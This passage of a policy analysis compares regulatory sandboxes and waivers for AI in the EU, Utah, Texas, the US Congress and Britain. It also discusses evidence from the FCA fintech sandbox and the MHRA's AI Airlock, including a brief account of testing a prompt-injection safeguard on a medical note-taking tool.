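It is also narrower than a waiver, because the rules continue to apply and the authority can order the firm to comply with them. Articles 57 and 58 give authorities no power to grant temporary derogations, although Buscemi and colleagues write that authorities may do so, for example from duties to keep documents or logs. Ahern lists the inability to relax rules among the reasons firms may stay away. Some American sandboxes do suspend rules.

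### Testing on real people without a sandbox

A firm can also test a high-risk system on real people without entering a sandbox. Article 60 allows this before the system goes on sale, under conditions that differ from those inside a sandbox:

| | Inside a sandbox | Outside, under Article 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The authority agrees a plan with the firm | The market surveillance authority approves a plan; 30 days of silence usually counts as approval |
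| Length | An appropriate period, which the authority can extend | Up to six months, plus six more if the firm gives notice and reasons |
| Protecting the people tested | The authority and the firm agree on safeguards | Informed consent, with an exception for law enforcement |
| Fines | Protection if the firm meets the conditions | No equivalent protection |
| What comes out | An exit report by the authority | The firm notifies the authority of the final outcomes |

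Unless a country's law rules out tacit consent, silence counts as approval, so a firm could truthfully describe its test as approved even if no official had read the plan. That approval would not be evidence that the test was well designed. Market surveillance authorities can inspect a test without warning, and the firm must report serious incidents and either reduce the risk or stop the test.

The firm must register the test in an EU database and obtain a unique identification number. Tests in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure, non-public section. Article 71 of the Act also keeps the details of other tests from the public unless the firm agrees to release them, so registration mainly helps the authorities.

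Before the test, each person must receive clear information about its purpose, conditions and expected length, and about how to have the system's output reversed or disregarded. People can refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and neither choice may harm them. They can also demand that their data be deleted. Police tests may go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, as long as the test does not harm the people involved and their data are deleted afterwards.

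Free consent is hard to get from job applicants, who may fear that refusing will count against them. The employer could reduce this fear by hiding refusals from recruiters. The trial would also have to leave each decision open long enough to reverse it, since correcting a ranking does little for an applicant once someone else has the job.

Consent can also distort the results. Suppose 10,000 people apply, and 1,000 of them have taken maternity leave. If 20 per cent of those who took leave consent, compared with 60 per cent of the other applicants, the test includes 200 people who took leave and 5,400 who did not. Even if the system treats all 200 fairly, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 1.5 per cent on the true failure rate for people who took leave, compared with 0.3 per cent if all 1,000 had taken part. The 200 may also differ from the 800 who refused, perhaps because the 200 had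 shorter breaks and less reason to worry. The consent rule is still justified, but a firm should publish how many people in each group refused.

This route originally covered only the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. The 2026 amendments extended it to AI in products such as medical devices, and a new Article 60a lets member states set up similar schemes for other products, including cars and aircraft. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*, the new provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026.

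### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The original Act required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, the same day the rules for hiring systems and other Annex III uses were due to apply. The amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, moved the sandbox deadline to 2 August 2027. A country can meet it by setting up a national sandbox, setting up a joint one, or joining another country's sandbox if that gives its firms equivalent coverage.

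The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025; timeline updated October 2026). The rules for hiring systems, which fall under Annex III, therefore start four months after the last permitted opening date for a sandbox. If a country opens its sandbox on that date and takes the full three months to select participants, a firm that applied immediately would hear on 2 November and have one month left, too little for the three-month trial in the example. Sandboxes that open at the deadline will therefore be much more useful to makers of medical devices than to firms hoping to sell a hiring system in 2027.

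The Commission adopted its detailed rules, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026 and published them the next day, almost a year after releasing the draft. They apply to every sandbox under the Act, so countries that had begun designing their own sandboxes will have to check those designs against the rules.

The amendments also allow, but do not require, the AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox. It would cover AI systems the office supervises, mainly those built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or another company in its group. A small firm that built its hiring tool on another company's model would go to a national sandbox, while a large model developer selling its own hiring tool might fall under the AI Office. However, CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes that some Annex III systems remain outside the office's exclusive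 control. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions' use of personal data, may open a separate sandbox for those institutions.

On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes of all kinds. According to the Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), the Council recommends that countries set clear rules on eligibility, liability, intellectual property and confidentiality, and have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. Sandboxes may also include temporary exemptions from legal requirements, according to the article.

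The recommendation probably changes little for AI Act sandboxes. It is not binding, and according to Europalov the Commission aimed its proposal at areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. It mentions exemptions but gives AI authorities no powers beyond those in Articles 57 and 58. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, nevertheless considers the proposal more important than it looks, as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The recommendation could matter for an AI product that also faces national rules, such as those on local transport, if a country runs a separate sandbox for them.

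### Spain's twelve systems

Spain was the only member state with a working AI sandbox, according to public information up to June 2025. Five countries were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and 16 had not made their plans known, which leaves one of the 27 members unaccounted for. These figures come from Ahern's article of August 2025, and *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) repeated them for the European Parliamentary Research Service in April 2026. Other sandboxes may have opened since June 2025.

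Spain created its pilot sandbox through Royal Decree 817/2023 in November 2023, before the EU had finished the AI Act, to try out the planned requirements for high-risk systems. The decree's selection criteria included how innovative and mature a system was and how it would affect the public, and they favoured a varied group of high-risk uses. The sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems.

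Under the decree, participants were to apply requirements such as risk management, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight, and then assess their own compliance. Such a self-assessment is better evidence than a developer's unsupported claim, because the authority can ask how the firm reached its conclusion. It is weaker than a test by independent experts, who might look for problems the firm had not considered.

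Marcelin credits the pilot with enabling AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, to publish guidance on complying with the Act in December 2025. This guidance is the pilot's clearest result so far. It can reach far more firms than a sandbox can admit, and it appeared two years before the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply.

A published count of participants does not show how many of the 12 systems met the requirements or what the firms had to change. Even if all 12 had passed every check, up to 22 per cent of similar systems could still fail, at the 95 per cent confidence level used for the 3/*n* rule. That calculation assumes a random sample, but the Spanish authorities deliberately chose a varied group of volunteers. The pilot is therefore better evidence of where firms find the Act hard to apply than of how often high-risk systems break it.

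### Capacity, coordination and the appeal to firms

Ahern argues that the national sandboxes face three difficulties, starting with capacity. By Ahern's count, 19 of the 27 member states had a sandbox for financial technology in 2024, so most governments know the format. But a financial regulator deals with an industry it understands, whereas an AI authority may have to judge a diagnostic tool one month and a hiring system the next, and consider fundamental rights as well as product safety.

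If each project takes half the time of two officials for six months, an authority with five full-time officials could handle ten projects a year. Article 58 requires sandboxes to "keep up with demand", which this authority could not do if 50 suitable firms applied. The final regulation allows for this in practice by letting authorities consider their resources when they select participants. Spain turns a few projects into general guidance, which is a sensible use of limited staff if the lessons apply to other firms.

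National authorities may interpret the Act differently, and Ahern warns that firms could respond with "sandbox arbitrage", choosing the country whose authority is easiest to satisfy. The Act may strengthen this incentive, because Article 58 requires participation to have the same legal effects throughout the EU. An exit report from a lenient authority would therefore carry as much legal weight as one from a strict authority.

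The Commission has responded by trying to make the sandboxes more alike. Under the December 2025 draft, authorities had to take common templates into account. Under the recitals of the final version, they should apply the templates and change them only where strictly necessary. This partly meets Ahern's demand for EU leadership. But a template only ensures that reports have the same headings. One authority may still accept ten test CVs under "bias testing" while another insists on 1,000.

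Ahern is also concerned that firms may not want to take part. They would have to show their unfinished product to a body that may later enforce the law against them, and would get neither relaxed rules nor a presumption of conformity in return. A firm that follows harmonised standards gets that presumption without having to disclose its problems to a regulator.

This argument will become stronger once those standards exist. By October 2026, EPRS could list only one, on quality management, and the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Until the others are published, a small firm's main alternative to a sandbox is to interpret the law itself or pay advisers to do so, and free guidance from a regulator compares well with both. Financial technology sandboxes, which have run for a decade, provide some evidence of whether firms value such guidance.

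Keeping exit reports confidential helps attract firms but makes their claims harder to verify. If authorities had to publish every report, customers could compare products, but fewer firms would volunteer, and those that did might choose only tests they expected to pass. As a compromise, authorities could publish each project's scope, methods and a summary of its results after the product goes on sale, leaving out trade secrets. The Act permits this if the firm agrees but does not require it.

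### Making the results comparable

Even published reports would be hard to compare if every authority tested in its own way. Suppose one country runs 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of CVs through the hiring system, counts a failure whenever the two CVs rank more than ten places apart, and finds 30 failures. Another country runs 50 pairs chosen by the firm, counts only gaps of more than 50 places, and finds none. The second report would make the same system look better.

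Buscemi and colleagues propose a common technical process to reduce this problem, with 29 activities that run from advice before the application to monitoring after the exit. In their "core" sandbox, the firm receives legal guidance and may bring test results it already has. In their "extended" sandbox, technical experts also test properties such as accuracy, bias, robustness and cybersecurity.

The hiring firm might need only the core version to learn how the Act's rules on bias apply to gaps in a CV, but it would need the extended version to find out whether its system marks down people who took maternity leave. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that this distinction has no basis in the Act, but an exit report should make clear which version the firm received. Otherwise a customer might assume that experts had tested the system when officials had only discussed its paperwork.

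Buscemi and colleagues use the 29 activities to derive 15 requirements for the testing environment. They link each requirement to the activities it supports and, for high-risk systems, to the duties in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. If an authority records which test it used for each duty, another authority can repeat the test or see which duties nobody tested. An open-source program called the Sandbox Configurator would assemble a suitable environment for each project. Authorities could also send firms to the EU's shared testing facilities, which the final regulation encourages them to use.

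Buscemi and colleagues call their reading of the law provisional, because the EU had not yet issued official technical guidelines or harmonised standards. Their framework is for organising and tracing the tests. It would show that the two countries had tested the hiring system differently, and sharing one configuration could make them use the same 1,000 pairs. Someone would still have to decide how many failures in 1,000 the law allows, and if each national authority sets its own limit, the same test result could pass in one country and fail in another.

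## Sandboxes that suspend rules, and the dispute over them

The EU's AI sandboxes leave the law in force, but several American schemes suspend rules by granting waivers. A waiver can produce evidence that no ordinary test could, for example on how well an AI system does a job reserved for doctors, but it removes a protection before anybody has that evidence.

### How a waiver works in Utah

Utah set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a sandbox that can suspend state rules. A firm tells the office what its product does and which Utah rule stands in the way. The head of the agency that normally enforces the rule must sign any waiver along with the office, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Before signing, the firm gives the office a working version of the product to attack, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

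Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) sets the conditions for waiving rules. The firm must have the expertise and money to run the test, a plan for monitoring risks, and a product with substantial potential benefits that "may outweigh identified risks". The word "may" makes the requirement on benefits easy to meet. The agreement must specify the limits on use, the safeguards, the rules waived, what the firm tells consumers and what it reports. The office must audit the firm regularly.

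A waiver lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, for a year each time. The office can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Once the waiver ends, the rule applies again, so the firm has to comply or withdraw the product unless lawmakers have changed the rule.

The first agreement, in December 2024, was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental wellness app for schools to offer teenagers (TechBuzz News, 2024). Dentacor followed with a tool to help diagnose dental conditions. The best-documented agreement is with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions.

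### Doctronic's prescription renewals

The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's published copy is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The state's licensing division promises in the agreement not to take action over unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI authorises a renewal. The promise also covers doctors whose names appear on the renewals but do not deal with the patient themselves. Privacy and cybersecurity law still apply, and patients can still sue.

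A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed drugs, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of drugs it could renew had about 190 entries.

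Supervision becomes lighter in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The firm reports monthly on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm it learns of. The agreement lists the rate at which doctors concur as a benchmark but sets no pass mark.

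Doctronic supported its application with a study, co-written by its chief executive, Matt Pavelle, of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. However, those consultations were not prescription renewals, and agreement in the pilot was lower.

### What the first months showed

The state published results in May 2026, during the pilot's first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor, according to TechTarget. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has begun an independent review.

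At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of those recommendations. In the first phase, a doctor can stop all 65. In the second, the prescriptions reach the pharmacy before a doctor looks at them. In the third, a random sample of 5 to 10 per cent would include only about three to six of the 65.

Many of these disagreements may be harmless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, says Doctronic had rated none of the reported disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the firm nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside red team had found potential weaknesses under deliberate attack, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not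 yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The absence of serious incidents is weak evidence that the AI is safe, because doctors had approved every prescription. The second phase would be more informative, though doctors could still intervene soon after each renewal. Even if none of the 1,000 patients in that phase came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 0.3 per cent by the 3/*n* rule.

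Agreement is also a poor measure of safety if the doctor and the AI are missing the same information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a dispensing record may not show recent kidney tests or a new diagnosis. If a patient's kidneys have deteriorated and neither the AI nor the reviewing doctor can see the test, they may agree on a dangerous renewal. The office considered requiring access to patients' full health records, but recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to grant it and record why any declined. It argued that the pilot's drug list already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory tests, and that pharmacists and telehealth services often renew prescriptions without full records too. By one estimate, 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary-care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the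 pilot is meant to help.

### The doctors' objections

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. In a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed, the board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. The members argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without such a decision may stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years. The American College of Physicians objected on similar grounds to any renewal that a doctor does not review at the time.

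The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The response addresses the call for an immediate suspension, but not the objection to the later phases. The office has since begun meeting regularly with a working group from the board.

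Criticism changed the agreement. After board members publicly questioned several drugs on the list, the office removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines. Doctronic must now complete 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group can move to the second phase. This is a better test because 250 renewals of allergy tablets show little about renewing blood thinners.

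The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service undermined one of the main protections. The agreement preserved patients' right to sue, but the terms denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, four months after launch, the office proposed removing the denial and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says participants may not broadly disclaim liability and must have malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

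### Later agreements with pass marks

Utah's agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, is more specific. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the rate at which doctors agree with the AI's decisions to exceed 98 per cent on the first 250 requests and 99 per cent on the next 1,000. The AI may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must pass the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania. If the two firms count agreement in the same way, Doctronic's early rate of 91 per cent would not have met this standard.

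A system can pass the test even if its true agreement rate is below the pass mark. To exceed 98 per cent on 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 97 per cent would stay within that limit about one time in eight.

In September 2026, Nolla Health launched a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a first stage of 100 patients, in which a doctor approves each prescription, and a second of 500, in which prescriptions are reviewed daily after they are issued. The state requires at least 95 per cent agreement, and the AI must stop every time a patient should be excluded, for example because of pregnancy. The agreement threshold is lower than Legion's, even though the office considers starting a treatment riskier than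 renewing one. This may be reasonable, since the creams are low-risk and doctors may prefer different ones.

A state waiver does not exempt a pilot from federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law also technically bars AI from handling prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The pilots therefore depend partly on federal regulators choosing not to act, which a state agreement cannot guarantee.

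### Whether the pilots have changed the law

Utah says it grants waivers mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule needs updating. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists five laws it has supported since 2024, but attributes none of them to a pilot's results. The one most closely related to a pilot is a 2025 law that restricts how mental health chatbots use personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. ElizaChat had signed its agreement only in December 2024, so lawmakers could have had little evidence from its pilot.

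A 2026 law added to the scheme an agreement that clarifies how an existing rule applies to an AI product without waiving the rule, according to the Better Utah Institute. This is closer to the EU's approach and may be enough for a firm whose problem is an unclear rule.

Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October 2026. In late November, the office's website still listed October as the end date and described any continuation as the office's decision. Utah has not yet rewritten its prescribing rules in response to the pilot.

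### Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, created a broader scheme under the state's Department of Information Resources. A firm can test an AI system for up to 36 months without a licence or other authorisation that Texas law normally requires, and the department can extend this period for good cause. State authorities may not punish the firm for breaking a waived rule. The Act's own prohibitions still apply, including those on AI intended to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Participants report every quarter on performance, risks and consumer feedback, and the department reports to lawmakers every year. An initial test can last three times as long as in Utah, but the Act does not require staged supervision like Doctronic's.

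### The federal SANDBOX Act

The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would allow waivers of federal rules. Applications would go to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). An applicant would need a business incorporated or based mainly in the United States, or a plan to establish one. It could request waivers of federal regulations and guidance, but not directly of a statute. For example, the maker of the invented hiring system could ask for a waiver of an agency's rules on recruitment tests, but not of the civil rights law behind them.

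The OSTP director forwards the application to each agency whose rules it concerns. Each agency has 90 days to decide and can ask for another 30. If an agency misses the deadline, the director must presume that it does not object and may proceed, so a waiver could take effect even if no expert at the agency has assessed it. If an agency refuses, the applicant can appeal to the director, who can approve the waiver anyway. The director can also propose waivers, and if one succeeds, other firms can apply to use it.

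A waiver lasts two years and the director can renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The director must grant each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the firm has breached its agreement and cannot correct the breach. During a term, the director can revoke a waiver only for an uncorrected breach. A harmful product could therefore keep its waiver until the term ended, unless the agreement set a limit on harm.

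Under the bill, firms must report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and consumers keep their existing rights to sue. Agencies weigh a product's benefits, including jobs and business efficiency, against three kinds of risk: harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". This definition would probably not cover the harm to a qualified applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects.

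Congress would not approve individual waivers, but each year the director would send it a list of rules to amend or repeal because firms had operated safely without them. The director could also add any rule that "should be repealed, for any reason". Congress could then repeal the listed rules through a fast-track vote, with only two hours of debate in the House of Representatives.

The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *SANDBOX Act*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

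### Britain's proposed AI Growth Lab

In October 2025, the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab that would relax or suspend particular rules for supervised trials in areas such as health care, transport and professional services. In its call for evidence, it asked whether central government or individual regulators should run the trials, and how to make successful changes permanent more quickly. The government said it would not relax certain protections, including those for safety, consumers, workers and fundamental rights. These limits would address many objections to waivers, but they could exclude some of the most useful trials. For example, a rule that only doctors may renew prescriptions is partly a safety rule, so a strict reading of the limits would rule out a pilot like Doctronic's.

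### Are these trials or deregulation?

Supporters argue that lawmakers wrote many rules for human professionals and could not have foreseen AI. They say such a rule may block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent, and that nobody can learn whether the product is safe while it is illegal. Cruz said his bill would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe, to build, to compete within a defined space", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* (2025). Supporters also expect more investment, but investment would not show that the products are safe.

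Critics see the experiment as a pretext. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, warned that the bill would let the White House do favours for large technology companies, according to *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*. The bill would let a White House official overrule the agency that knows the risk best, though it does not mention favours.

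To verify that a product is safe without the rule, a trial needs a hypothesis that could turn out false, a measure of harm, a comparison and a rule for stopping. The schemes meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Scheme | Hypothesis | Measure of harm | Comparison | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, Doctronic | "Clinical equivalency" with ordinary care, with no margin stated | Complaints, known harm and risk ratings of disagreements | Doctors reviewing the same cases | The state may stop it at any time; no numerical limit |
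| Utah, Legion | Over 98%, then over 99% agreement | Complaints and known harm | Doctors reviewing the same cases | Failure keeps it from advancing |
| Utah, Nolla | At least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions | Severe harm, reported within 24 hours | Doctors reviewing the same cases | Severe harm returns it to full review by doctors |
| Texas | None required | Quarterly reports on performance and risk | None required | Removal possible if the risk is undue; no numerical limit |
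| SANDBOX Act | None required | Harmful incidents, reported within 72 hours | None required | Revocation for an uncorrected breach |
| AI Growth Lab | Not set in the proposal | Not set in the proposal | Not set in the proposal | Testing would stop if risks became unacceptable |

Critics' claim that waivers remove protection without a safety test is too strong for Utah's first phases, when a doctor still approves every prescription. The claim is much more accurate for the federal bill, which would require applicants to describe the risks and how they would reduce them, but not to test the product before selling it to the public.

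Even Utah's agreements lack a comparison with patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argues that busy clinics often approve renewals with little individual review. That may well be true, but the pilot does not measure how often those renewals go wrong. The office also acknowledges an unknown bias because users select themselves. People who choose an AI service may be younger or healthier than other patients, in which case they would suffer less harm no matter who renewed their prescriptions.

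Utah could fill much of this gap at modest cost. Independent doctors could review a random mix of renewals by the AI and by ordinary clinics, with full health records but without knowing who made each decision. If they objected to 9 per cent of both groups' renewals, the 91 per cent figure would look much less worrying. If they objected to the same share of the AI's renewals but only 2 per cent of the clinics', the state would have a strong reason to keep a doctor in charge of each renewal.

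## What studies and British trials show about sandboxes

Economists have studied Britain's FCA sandbox using comparison groups, which Utah's pilots lack, but they mainly studied how much money firms raised. Two British regulators have since run sandboxes for AI products. These trials produced more direct evidence about errors, but from very few products.

### Firms raised more money after entering

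Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues studied the first five rounds of the FCA's sandbox, which accepted 118 of 375 applicants, in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024). Accepted firms spent six months testing products such as salary advances on a limited number of customers. After excluding large companies and firms with incomplete records, the researchers tracked the fundraising of 56 start-ups from 2014 to mid-2019.

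Firms entered the sandbox in rounds, so the researchers could compare firms already in it with firms that would enter later. On average, a firm raised money in 6.1 per cent of quarters. Entry increased the chance of raising money in a given quarter by 3.1 percentage points, or about half. If quarters are independent, the chance of raising money at least once in two years rises from about 40 per cent to 54 per cent.

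Cornelli and colleagues also report that sandbox firms raised about 15 per cent more capital, or $700,000 for an average deal. They then compared 54 of these firms with 158 firms of similar age, industry and location that had never entered the sandbox, and found almost the same increase.

The 15 per cent figure is harder to interpret than the change in the chance of raising money. If firms raised money 50 per cent more often and the deals stayed the same size, the total would also rise by 50 per cent. The figure is lower partly because the researchers added one to every amount before taking its logarithm, to handle the many quarters in which a firm raised nothing. This makes the result depend on the unit of currency. Going from zero to $1 million counts as an increase of 0.69 if the amounts are in millions and 13.8 if they are in dollars. A separate model that used the amounts directly also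 showed an increase, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### Help from the sandbox, or a good choice of firms?

These comparisons are open to selection bias, because the firms that enter a sandbox may already differ from those that do not. Cornelli and colleagues found that about 75 per cent of sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60 per cent of similar firms outside. Selection alone could produce that gap. Suppose that strong start-ups have an 80 per cent chance of surviving and weak ones a 50 per cent chance, and that the sandbox helps neither. If five in six sandbox firms are strong, but only one in three outside firms are, the expected survival rates are 75 and 60 per cent.

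The FCA selects firms with innovative products and well-developed test plans, so some difference of this kind is likely. Matching firms by age and location does not remove it, because two firms of the same age in the same city can have very different products.

Comparing early entrants with later ones works better, since the FCA eventually accepted both groups, but the timing of entry could still distort the comparison. A firm might apply just as its product becomes attractive to investors, or put off raising money until the FCA has accepted it. Cornelli and colleagues found few differences between the rounds, and no sign that firms were already raising more money before they entered. This makes timing less likely to explain the whole effect, but the researchers still warn that entry was not random.

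Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a different conclusion about the same five rounds. They found that sandbox firms did better than similar firms outside the sandbox, but found no significant improvement after entry. These results are consistent with the FCA choosing good firms and doing little to improve them.

Their sample was too small to rule out the improvement that Cornelli and colleagues found. The fundraising data contained about 626 quarterly observations from 38 sandbox firms. If half of those observations came before the firms entered the sandbox, a rise from 6.1 to 9.2 per cent would reach statistical significance only about three times in ten.

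Hellmann and colleagues also found that after a start-up entered the sandbox, more new firms appeared in its industry and other start-ups there raised more money. If the sandbox caused this, it also helped the outside firms that both studies used for comparison, so both would underestimate its effect. But the FCA may have admitted firms from industries that were already growing quickly. Industries with at least one sandbox firm made up 5 per cent of all industries in the data but contained 51 per cent of the high-growth companies.

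Selection is an even bigger problem for comparisons between countries. *The impact of the regulatory sandbox on the fintech industry* (Goo and Heo, 2020) examined nine of the first countries to adopt sandboxes and concluded that sandboxes increased venture investment in fintech. But governments may be more likely to open a sandbox when the industry is already growing. Britain's share of the world's fintech funding, for example, rose from under 15 per cent in 2010–2014 to over 20 per cent in 2015–2019, but the first firms entered its sandbox nearly two years into the second period.

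The FCA could help settle the question by giving researchers the names of the 257 rejected applicants, which it does not publish. Researchers could then compare firms that were narrowly accepted with firms that were narrowly rejected. A lottery would be even better whenever a round has more equally qualified applicants than places.

### Funding does not measure safety

Even a perfect estimate of the effect on funding would not show that the sandbox made products safer. Funding was already significantly higher in the first quarter after entry, while the six-month tests were still under way, so investors could not have known the final results. They were responding to the FCA's decision to admit the firm or to its supervision of the firm.

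Investors responded most strongly when they knew least about a firm. After a firm entered the sandbox, new investors put in 4.1 per cent more and existing investors 2.5 per cent more. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained about half as much as others. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that the sandbox reassures investors and reduces what firms spend on understanding the rules.

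Firm survival can even be a misleading measure of safety. Suppose a test reveals that an automated adviser recommends loans that customers cannot afford. If the firm withdraws the adviser and closes, the sandbox has protected customers, but a study of survival would count the firm as a failure. If the test misses the problem and the firm prospers, the same study would count it as a success.

Cornelli and colleagues wrote that it was too early to measure the effect on consumers and that there were no systematic data on the firms' revenue or customers. Hellmann and colleagues measured company size, fundraising and the entry of new firms. A study of consumer outcomes would instead compare complaints, losses and compensation per customer between sandbox products and similar products outside the sandbox.

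Preliminary research by the FCA (2026) found that about 71 per cent of its former participants were still active in September 2026. This figure has no comparison group, and an active firm may have dropped the product it tested. The FCA says it is now checking whether the original products still operate. This matters increasingly for AI, because 37 per cent of recent applications to the FCA's innovation services involved AI, up from 31 per cent in 2025.

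### Seven medical products in the AI Airlock

The most detailed public account of what happens in a sandbox comes from medical AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom, opened its AI Airlock in April 2024. The pilot ran for a year and produced four case studies, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). One of its main subjects was how an AI system should explain its results. The agency chose seven of 51 applicants for the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to May 2026.

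The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) sets out the questions for each product:

| Product | What it does | Main question | How the Airlock examined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Drafts notes from doctors' consultations | When does note-taking become clinical advice? | Tests and workshop |
| Nu & Aegis, by Numan | Converses with and monitors people losing weight | When does a wellness product become a medical device? | Workshop only |
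| Safe Summarisation, by NHS England | Summarises hospital records at discharge | How can the health service monitor and update it? | Tests and workshop |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye diseases | How can a firm monitor a product with very few patients? | Workshop only |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by cancer risk | How can a firm detect worse results for some skin tones? | Workshop only |
| PANProfiler Colorectal, by Panakeia | Analyses tissue slides for bowel cancer | Which measures of accuracy are suitable? | Tests and workshop |
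| Octopath | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | How should a firm evaluate and retrain it? | Workshop only |

Only three of the seven products were tested in the Airlock. For the other four, experts discussed the product and imagined scenarios at a workshop in February 2026. The MHRA uses "real-world testing" to mean tests on past or synthetic data that cannot affect a patient's care, so the tests were more limited than the phrase suggests. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* says that the developers carried out all the tests and analysis themselves. The agency helped to frame the hypotheses and advised on methods. As in Spain's pilot, the evidence comes from the developers, and a regulator reviews it.

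### Finding errors in medical notes

TORTUS produced the clearest numbers. Its developer tested two safeguards, first in a controlled environment and then in a shadow run, which processes notes in the background without affecting care. One safeguard, which removes hallucinated content, worked in both settings. The other, which blocks prompt injection, kept the system closer to its intended task in the controlled test but had no significant effect in the shadow run, because ordinary users were not attacking the system.

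Both results for the second safeguard can be correct. The controlled test shows that it helps against an attack, and the shadow run shows that attacks do not explain most problems in ordinary use. A developer that tested only against attackers might work on the wrong problem, but removing the safeguard because nobody attacked during the trial would be just as unwise.

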